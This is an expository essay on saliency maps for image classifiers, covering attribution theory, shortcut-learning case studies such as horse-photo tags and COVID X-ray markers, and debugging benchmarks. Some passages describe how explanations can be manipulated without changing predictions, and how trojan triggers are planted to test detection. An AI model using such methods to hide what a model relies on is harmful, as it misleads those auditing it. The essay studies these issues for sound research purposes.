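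Suppose the logit for "sparrow" is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the logit for "finch" is x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two pixels. The difference between the logits is 2x₁, so the second pixel has no effect on the choice of species. If we add 10x₂ to both logits, the difference stays the same, but the gradient map for "sparrow" changes from (3, 0.5) to (3, 10.5). The map now ranks the second pixel as more important than the first, although it still has no effect on the choice.

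*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, published in 2023, demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. <br>

The paper compares heat maps from the last convolutional layer before and after the change. The maps computed from probabilities stayed the same, but those computed from logits were badly distorted and tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class.

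Computing maps from probabilities seems the obvious solution, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for it. Whether to use probabilities or logits depends on what counts as the network's output. If the logits are the real output and the probabilities are only a convenient way to display them, the two versions of VGG19 are different models and should get different maps. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, and people act on the ranking of the classes, so it makes more sense to treat the two versions as the same classifier.

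Probabilities have problems of their own. The gradient of the log probability of class c is

∇log p_c = ∇f_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

so g cancels, but the whole expression shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. If "sparrow" has a probability of 0.999 in the toy example, the gradient is only (0.002, 0). Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can swamp such small values. They also show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss, which is minus the log probability, can change its gradient a great deal. A ripple of 0.001 × sin(10,000x) moves the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

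*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and similar methods tend to do better with probabilities, and integrated gradients and similar methods with logits, while results for plain gradient methods fluctuate. To explain why the network chose sparrow rather than finch, one can map the difference between their two logits, which avoids both the shift and the shrinking. In the toy example, the gradient of this difference is (2, 0) regardless of g or the network's confidence.

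### Why ordinary gradient maps still look sensible

Logit gradients often pick out the object in a photograph, which is surprising if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains a rough model of what images of each class look like, without being trained to. Under this interpretation, e^(fᵢ(x)) is proportional to how likely the image x is among images of class i. Adding g to every logit changes how likely each image is overall, but not how likely each class is for a given image. A logit gradient for "sparrow" therefore mixes what makes the image typical of sparrow photographs with what distinguishes a sparrow from a finch.

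They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An ordinary 18-layer ResNet reached 78.01% accuracy. A version trained to model the images better reached 72.20%, one trained to model them worse reached 74.87%, and one trained with a penalty on large gradients reached 76.60%. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest with the image's average colour and measured accuracy again. The network that modelled images better and the one with the gradient penalty kept more of their accuracy, and the one that modelled images worse did worst.

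Part of that could come from the networks' differing tolerance of damaged images, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary ResNet's input. The gradients from the two better networks identified the ResNet's unimportant pixels more successfully than its own gradients did. This fits their hypothesis, but it also means that a map can do well on a pixel-removal test of one network even though it was computed from another network's gradients.

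Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. They also recommend that pixel-removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy, because the logit may change only because the edited image is less typical. Adding the same function g to every logit changes the gradients but not the predicted probabilities, so someone could also choose g to hide what a model relies on. Heo and colleagues had already altered networks' saliency maps without harming the networks' performance.

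### Small changes to the photograph

A map can also change while the network stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for changes to each, too small for a person to notice, that would alter the map but not the predicted class. Their program changed each photograph in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most. Among the versions that kept the prediction the same, it chose the one whose map differed most from the original map. For a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlight from the truck to a cloud above it.

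Even random noise changed the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP. A viewer would notice less change than this figure suggests, because they also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps much the same. The deliberate changes altered the maps far more, although they affected integrated gradients least.

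Their explanation starts from how fast the gradient itself changes. For a small change δ to the image,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero and the map never changes. In a network with many inputs, tiny changes can add up. Take a unit with 150,528 equal weights whose squares sum to 1. Raising every input by 0.01 moves the unit's total by 3.9, because all the changes push the same way. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the total by about 0.01.

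If the whole network were that one unit followed by a curve, every score would be scaled by the same factor and the pixels would keep the same ranking. Deep networks have many units with different weights, and a small change can switch some on and others off, so the ranking changes too.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Their program changed an image to minimise

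(distance from the new map to the target map)² + γ × (change in the network's outputs)²

where γ sets how much weight the outputs get. With this they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. In another case the map spelled out a message saying that someone had manipulated the explanation. They ran 100 trials on VGG-16 for each of six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The classification never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

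### Corners, curvature and smoothing

A function with two inputs shows how the map can change so much when the output doesn't. Let f(a, b) be the larger of a and b, which a network can compute as b + ReLU(a − b). The output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. All the importance has moved from a to b, even though the two points are almost the same.

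The points where the output equals 1 form two straight lines that meet at a corner. The gradient is always perpendicular to such a line, so it swings round at the corner. In a network with thousands of inputs the lines become surfaces with a great many corners. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the direction of the gradient can turn between two images with the same output:

change in direction ≤ (largest curvature) × (distance along the surface)

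The proof covers networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes softplus almost identical to the ReLU, while a small β rounds off the corner. The largest possible curvature is proportional to β, so lowering β reduces it. The proposed remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and compute the map from a copy that uses softplus with β around 1.

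In the example above, with β = 1, the gradient becomes (0.5025, 0.4975) at one point and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the other, so the map hardly changes. On real photographs, lowering β restored the original map after a manipulation. Even when an attacker targeted the smoothed map directly, it was much harder to change than the unsmoothed one. SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well, and Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two kinds of smoothing are closely related for a network with one layer. Softplus needs less compute because it takes one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one for each noisy copy.

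A smoothed map does not describe the classifier exactly. At (1, 0.99) the smoothed function returns about 1.69 instead of 1, and its gradient gives b nearly half the importance, although a tiny change to b has no effect on the real output. But the smoothed map is the better guide to larger changes. If a falls from 1 to 0.9, the output drops only to 0.99 because b then determines it, whereas the plain gradient, (1, 0), implies a drop to 0.9.

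Ghorbani and colleagues say their results don't show that the methods are broken. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one image, so if a nearly identical image produces a very different map, the network's sensitivity really does differ between the two. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the scan would move the highlight, the doctor shouldn't treat the highlighted spot as a stable finding about the patient.

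### The same map for opposite behaviour

Users often infer more from a map than its numbers support. They can't safely infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output, or from an attribution of zero that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

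One feature is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three models:

- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line that passes through 1 at x = 1.
- Model C falls from 1 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then rises exactly as model A does.

With a single feature, completeness forces its attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 | Gradient at 1 |
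|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |

A and B get the same attribution, even though raising x increases A's output and decreases B's. C gets zero attribution, but near x = 1 it behaves exactly like A. The attributions correctly measure how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, but they don't show how it would respond to a further change in x.

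Now suppose someone sees only the attribution of 1 and has to say whether the model is rising or falling. If they say "rising" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. The two always add up to 1, just as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in the same form. For any two kinds of local behaviour, and any rule for telling them apart from the attributions,

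specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's worst-case probability, across models, of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case probability of recognising the second.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Two further assumptions concern the question and the models:

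- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values that the user is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

With many features, the proof uses a model that depends on only one of them. Linearity and completeness then make that feature's attribution equal to the model's output at the input being explained minus its average output over the baseline. The model's behaviour far from that input can give the average any value without changing its behaviour nearby, so any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, such as all the pixels in a watermark.

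A medical example of the risk is a study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, its measure of patients' survival. The conclusion may be correct, but the Shapley values alone can't establish it.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that trained networks often behave like model B. It also doesn't cover linear models or plain gradients. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the usual attribution methods recover the behaviour. Plain gradients aren't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly identify whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the change in the feature is small enough. In the table, the gradient column distinguishes A from B. Gradients lose this advantage for larger changes.

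They also worked out the average case for a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, for certain baselines, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

### Eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and shellfish age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and examined 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, ran the network on 20 of these variations, and recorded how the output changed.

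They tried to use each attribution to answer two questions. The first was whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know. The second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to anyone checking whether a model depends on a watermark.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images.

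The results for tabular data are more worrying than those for images, because people do ask what would happen if one number in a loan application changed. On images, Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and sampled 10 pixels for each test. Few users want to know what happens when a single pixel gets slightly brighter, and users may still learn something from a map's broad regions. But someone who reads "this region counted towards the diagnosis" as "the diagnosis would weaken if this region changed a little" is making an inference that the theorem shows can fail.

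### Asking the model directly

If the question is what the model would do with a different input, the model can answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. To check whether an output depends on a feature, a user can try random values of that feature within a chosen range δ and look for a change of at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, n runs detect a sensitive model with probability at least

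1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the method never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs for 10 pixels of a watermark. A real watermark may cover hundreds of pixels, which makes searching through every possible change impractical, but a hospital rarely needs to do that. To check whether the watermark affects the diagnosis, it can remove the watermark from a set of scans and rerun the classifier once on each, as long as the edited scans still look like the training data.

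### Features that carry the same information

In a recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) make the broader claim that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A ranking is "stable" if retraining the model with a different random seed doesn't change it. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that attributions add up to the output.

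The core proof takes four lines and starts with two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't tie the two features, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

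The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that two such models exist. It is also unclear why a model's explanation should be stable in this sense. If two models rely on different features, their explanations ought to differ. The result matters more to someone who wants to draw conclusions about the world, such as a bank that tells an applicant which factor counted most, even though that factor would have been different after another training run.

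Caraker and colleagues also give formulas for how lopsided the rankings become. For gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, they derive that the favoured feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of its correlated partner, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.8 the ratio is 2.8. The derivation needs extra assumptions, including that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees use it, and they add a correction factor to match their experiments. A computer has checked 305 of their theorems and lemmas, which ensures that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions hold for a real model.

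One paper reports unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommends averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. It mainly studies the overall importance of features in tabular data, so its figures don't transfer to saliency maps of single photographs. It also wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and the theorem is about what users can infer from such methods.

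### Deciding what an explanation is for

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before agreeing on what an explanation is or what people should be able to do with it. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining a goal for explanations and 11% as including a study with users. These percentages are approximate, because in a sample of 25 of the model's answers, 88% matched those of human readers.

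Rudin and her co-authors want researchers to settle what an explanation is meant to be, which properties it needs, how to test it for a particular task, and how people will act on it. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they prefer models with built-in explanations where feasible.

One objection is that deep learning advanced through methods that worked long before anyone had a theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see whether predictions became more accurate. Explanations have no such measure, as the conflicting results of random-weight and pixel-removal tests show. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a way to make progress, because their tasks were narrow enough that the model's behaviour determined which answers were right.

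Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. They chose methods mainly for ease of use (53%) or popularity (47%), and only 29% mentioned rigorous research. Over three-quarters said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Yet 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it, so some of those who felt helped may have been using maps that looked right but weren't faithful to the model.

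## Using maps to find features a model should not rely on

Saliency maps look most useful in cases where someone noticed an odd highlight, edited that part of the image and found a fault that accuracy scores had missed. The map doesn't have to describe the model exactly, because the model's response to the edited image shows whether it relies on the highlighted feature. The fault is usually reliance on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task.

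### A source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a convolutional network, and the other was an older kind of classifier that summarises small patches of an image in a long list of statistics, called a Fisher vector, and applies a linear model to it. The network was better overall, with an average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%, but the two were almost equal on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

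The LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, while the maps for the Fisher vector classifier often had their highest scores in the bottom left corner, on a small copyright line naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this line because they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing it.

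Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". Damage to the photograph could explain the first result, but it wouldn't make the classifier label a car "horse". The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

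Some surprising highlights are less clearly faults. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water is a reasonable clue to a boat in most photographs, so whether it counts as spurious depends on what the classifier is for.

### Sorting the maps by computer

People first found the tag by looking at maps one at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. It shrinks the maps for one class to 20 by 20 values and links each map to the ones most like it. The links go into a matrix:

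L = D − W

Here W has a 1 wherever two maps have a link and a 0 elsewhere, and D lists how many links each map has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if two maps with a bright corner are linked only to each other, and two maps with a bright centre are linked only to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If all four maps were linked to one another, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, so there would be one group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the software looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

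SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse photographs: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. Grouping the photographs instead of the maps didn't reveal the tags, because the software sorted the photographs by overall composition and colour.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square inputs, so they had filled out each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. This often added strips of plain blue to aeroplane photographs, and one group of aeroplane maps highlighted those strips. To test the effect, the researchers tried five other ways of making the photographs square. All five lowered the average aeroplane score, and strips of random noise lowered it most.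 Adding plain strips of a suitable colour also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes.

Several of these researchers helped invent LRP, so they had a reason to pick cases that show it at its best. But the editing tests don't depend on LRP, and the aeroplane case is good evidence that maps can help researchers discover a problem, not just illustrate one they already know about.

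### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and the 408 positive ones mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

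The problem first showed when the networks were tested on X-rays from other hospitals, where they lost half of their predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues checked some less worrying explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it did not help either, which ruled out that the new X-rays were just harder to classify.

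The saliency maps suggested that the networks were also using features outside the lungs. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. Other maps highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, or the outlines of the heart and diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19.

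DeGrave and colleagues then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the images. The classifiers' diagnoses reliably changed for the altered images, so the changes together were enough to alter a diagnosis. Because the lungs and the markers changed at the same time, the test doesn't show which changes mattered.

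The clearest evidence came from editing the X-rays one feature at a time. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

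Testing at new hospitals can't replace this work, because some shortcuts also exist there. In both datasets, the networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and either could be related to the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. The swaps show that the markers matter but don't measure that share, which depends on how much of the lost performance came from shortcuts.

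### Planting faults on purpose

Published successes don't show how often maps fail, because people rarely publish the faults they missed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore created faults deliberately and checked whether 15 attribution methods could reveal them.

For the first fault, they put every bird in a set of photographs against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal present, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most methods' maps matched a mask of the background moderately well, with SSIM scores from 0.44 to 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

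Adebayo and colleagues also report scores of 0.78 to 0.98 for a second mask, on which VarGrad did best. They weighted this mask by each method's own map of the background without an animal, so these scores partly compare each method with itself. The scores for the first mask are better evidence, and they indicate that most of the maps reveal the fault.

The maps were less useful for other faults:

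- **Wrong labels:** After flipping 10% of the training labels, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for a mislabelled photograph with those from a network that had trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of which labels were wrong.
- **Lost weights:** As in the random-weight tests, guided backpropagation and several related methods gave nearly the same maps after a reset of the upper layers.
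- **The wrong kind of image:** For pictures of clothing, the gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits had an SSIM of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixels was almost zero. Someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed the mismatch.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The median ratings for a sound classifier were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3, so the testers had doubts, but some still recommended it. They rejected the mislabelled classifier more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and mostly gave its wrong predictions as their reason.

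A background fault is harder to spot from predictions because the classifier can be right for the wrong reason, so a map would be most valuable here. Most testers noticed that the highlights weren't where they expected, but some of them still didn't reject the classifier. All the testers saw maps, so the study can't show how they would have done without any. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

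### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers in the 2020 study knew where the fault was, but in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person inspecting the model does not. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

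They made sure that each network really used the feature before looking at any maps. For this they took images that a network had not put in the chosen class, added the feature, and calculated

spurious score = (images that switch to the chosen class) / (images tested)

A network counted as spurious if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

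The table shows how closely four methods' maps of hand X-rays matched the area of the planted feature. The scores are again SSIM values. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Method | Tag, network uses it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
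| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The scores in the first column are less encouraging when compared with those in the second. A tag has sharp edges, so it can light up in a map whether or not the network uses it. In the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it (0.76) than when the network used it (0.71). A bright tag is therefore a reason to edit the tag and run the network again, but by itself it is very weak evidence of a fault. Guided backpropagation got the best score for finding the tag and also the most false alarms on the hand X-rays, as expected of a method that tends to copy edges.

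The blur scores are low for all four methods, and the paper's conclusions rely on them. However, an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays, so the exact figures need checking.

An inspector who doesn't know about the tag will probably look at ordinary images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared maps of ordinary hand X-rays from the normal network and the network that used the tag. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown fault. The low scores make this conclusion somewhat uncertain, since the maps did differ, but two normal networks from separate training runs would also give different maps. An inspector usually has only one network and can't tell which differences matter.

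*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. It proposes a measure for directly comparing different types of explanation. But even if a computer can find a difference between two sets of maps, a person who sees only one set may not be able to use that difference.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, but only some knew that spurious features might be present. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, and a control group saw only predictions. A third group saw the training images that most influenced each prediction. A fourth saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital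 tag".

| What participants saw | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The maps helped a little, lowering the median rating by one point to 3. But a 3 is noncommittal, and the warning didn't help people with maps reach a firmer verdict. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the classifier. Without the warning, TCAV did no better than the maps, because someone has to name the concept before TCAV can test for it.

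### Confirming a suspicion and making a discovery

To test whether a network relies on a suspected feature, a researcher picks images that contain the feature, computes a saliency map for the class it might predict, and then edits the feature in or out to see whether the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues recommend the first two steps. The third is necessary because a map can highlight a feature that the network ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that a network can depend strongly on a feature with zero attribution, so a blank area on the map doesn't rule a feature out.

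A discovery requires more luck. The inspector has to open an image that contains the feature, map the right class and realise that the highlight is odd. The horse tag was in about 20% of the horse photographs, so someone who looked at ten random ones had a good chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the tag had been in 1% of them, the chance would have been about 10%. SpRAy raises that chance by covering every image, but it needs enough similar maps to form a group.

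How well a map exposes such a feature also depends on what kind of feature it is. A tag has a definite place, stands out from its surroundings and obviously has nothing to do with horses. A blurred background has no outline, and a highlight on it could mean that the network uses the colour, the objects in it or the sharpness. Maps did reasonably well with the sky and bamboo backgrounds in 2020, so the size of the region isn't the whole problem. Those backgrounds differed visibly, and the researchers knew about the difference in advance.

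Real medical data contains features of this less visible kind. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with classifiers designed to detect particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists put together, sharpness and contrast were enough to separate positive from negative cases. The other three, which medical professionals had curated, had no such shortcuts. A saliency map can't clearly show that a whole image is slightly too sharp. The classifiers avoid this problem by testing the data directly, but they can only find shortcuts that someone has thought of, and a shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a given model uses it.

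### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

In medicine, researchers often judge maps by whether they highlight what a doctor would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. Grad-CAM matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists who outlined the same X-rays. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small or complicated shapes, which isn't surprising because Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the image.

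This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease. It is much weaker evidence about whether they are faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, an outline records what a network should use, which may differ from what it does use.

A good match between a map and a radiologist's outline is ambiguous too. Durak, Aktas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, describe networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. Such a network would miss untreated patients, who need it most. The drain can run through the same part of the chest that a radiologist would outline, so a map centred on the drain could match the outline well. Covering the drain and running the network again would reveal the problem, but comparing the map with the outline might not.

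The review also mentions mammography networks that learned the characteristics of one manufacturer's machines, which also have no clear location in the image. Durak and colleagues warn radiologists not to choose between conflicting maps by picking the one that fits their clinical intuition, since that defeats the purpose of checking. They recommend looking at validation data and raising the conflict with the vendor or the hospital's technical team. They also call a highlight in the wrong part of the image an immediate red flag. This is sound advice if it leads to a test, but the planted-tag experiment produced false alarms, so a highlight alone is not enough reason to reject a network.

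### Judging maps by engineering tasks

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that interpretability tools have found surprisingly few faults that people didn't already know about. They think the tools should be tested on engineering tasks, such as finding a fault someone has hidden in a network. They hid trojans, which make a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the image, and tested whether 16 attribution methods would highlight the trigger.

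Each map's score was its average distance from a perfect map, which has 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one consistently beat a blank map. A map can show the trigger clearly and still lose to a blank one. If the trigger covers 2% of the image, a blank map is off by 0.02 on average, while a map with 1 on the trigger and 0.03 everywhere else is off by 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.029. However, a blank map is also easy to beat, because a map that marked a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would score better.

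A deeper objection is that a saliency map only describes images the user already has, so no map will show a trigger that isn't in any of them. If the trigger is in some of them, the user could perhaps find it without a map, by sorting the images by the network's output and looking for what the highest-scoring ones have in common. Someone who did this with the horse photographs might well have noticed the copyright line.

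People who use maps to generate hypotheses reply that a map doesn't need to be right every time. Editing one region and running the network again takes little work, but it is hard to know which region to edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps to find the blue strips, which they had missed by eye, and DeGrave and colleagues used them to draw up a short list of candidates to test. DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such networks in hospitals, but their study supports the whole sequence of external tests, maps and edits better than it supports maps alone.

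I find the reply convincing as a defence of looking at maps, but the maps must still meet the engineers' standard, because a source of hypotheses is only useful if it saves time. Following false leads takes time, and a team may stop searching if the maps look clean. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations may not transfer to real-world debugging, and proposes a shared collection of decoy datasets and faulty models. Such a collection would allow a fair comparison between a team given the maps and a team given only the images, predictions and editing software, based on how many of the hidden faults each finds in the same number of hours.

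## How a bird classifier built on prototypes works

A saliency map describes a network after it has been trained, so someone always has to check that the description is accurate. Rudin prefers to train models whose explanations are part of the calculation that produces the prediction. She and her colleagues tried this on bird photographs with ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). Most later prototype classifiers are variations on this design.

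### The case for built-in explanations

Rudin and colleagues object that one model can reproduce another's outputs while using different features. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race may only make up for nonlinear patterns that a linear model can't capture. Rudin and colleagues still consider it unclear how COMPAS depends on race.

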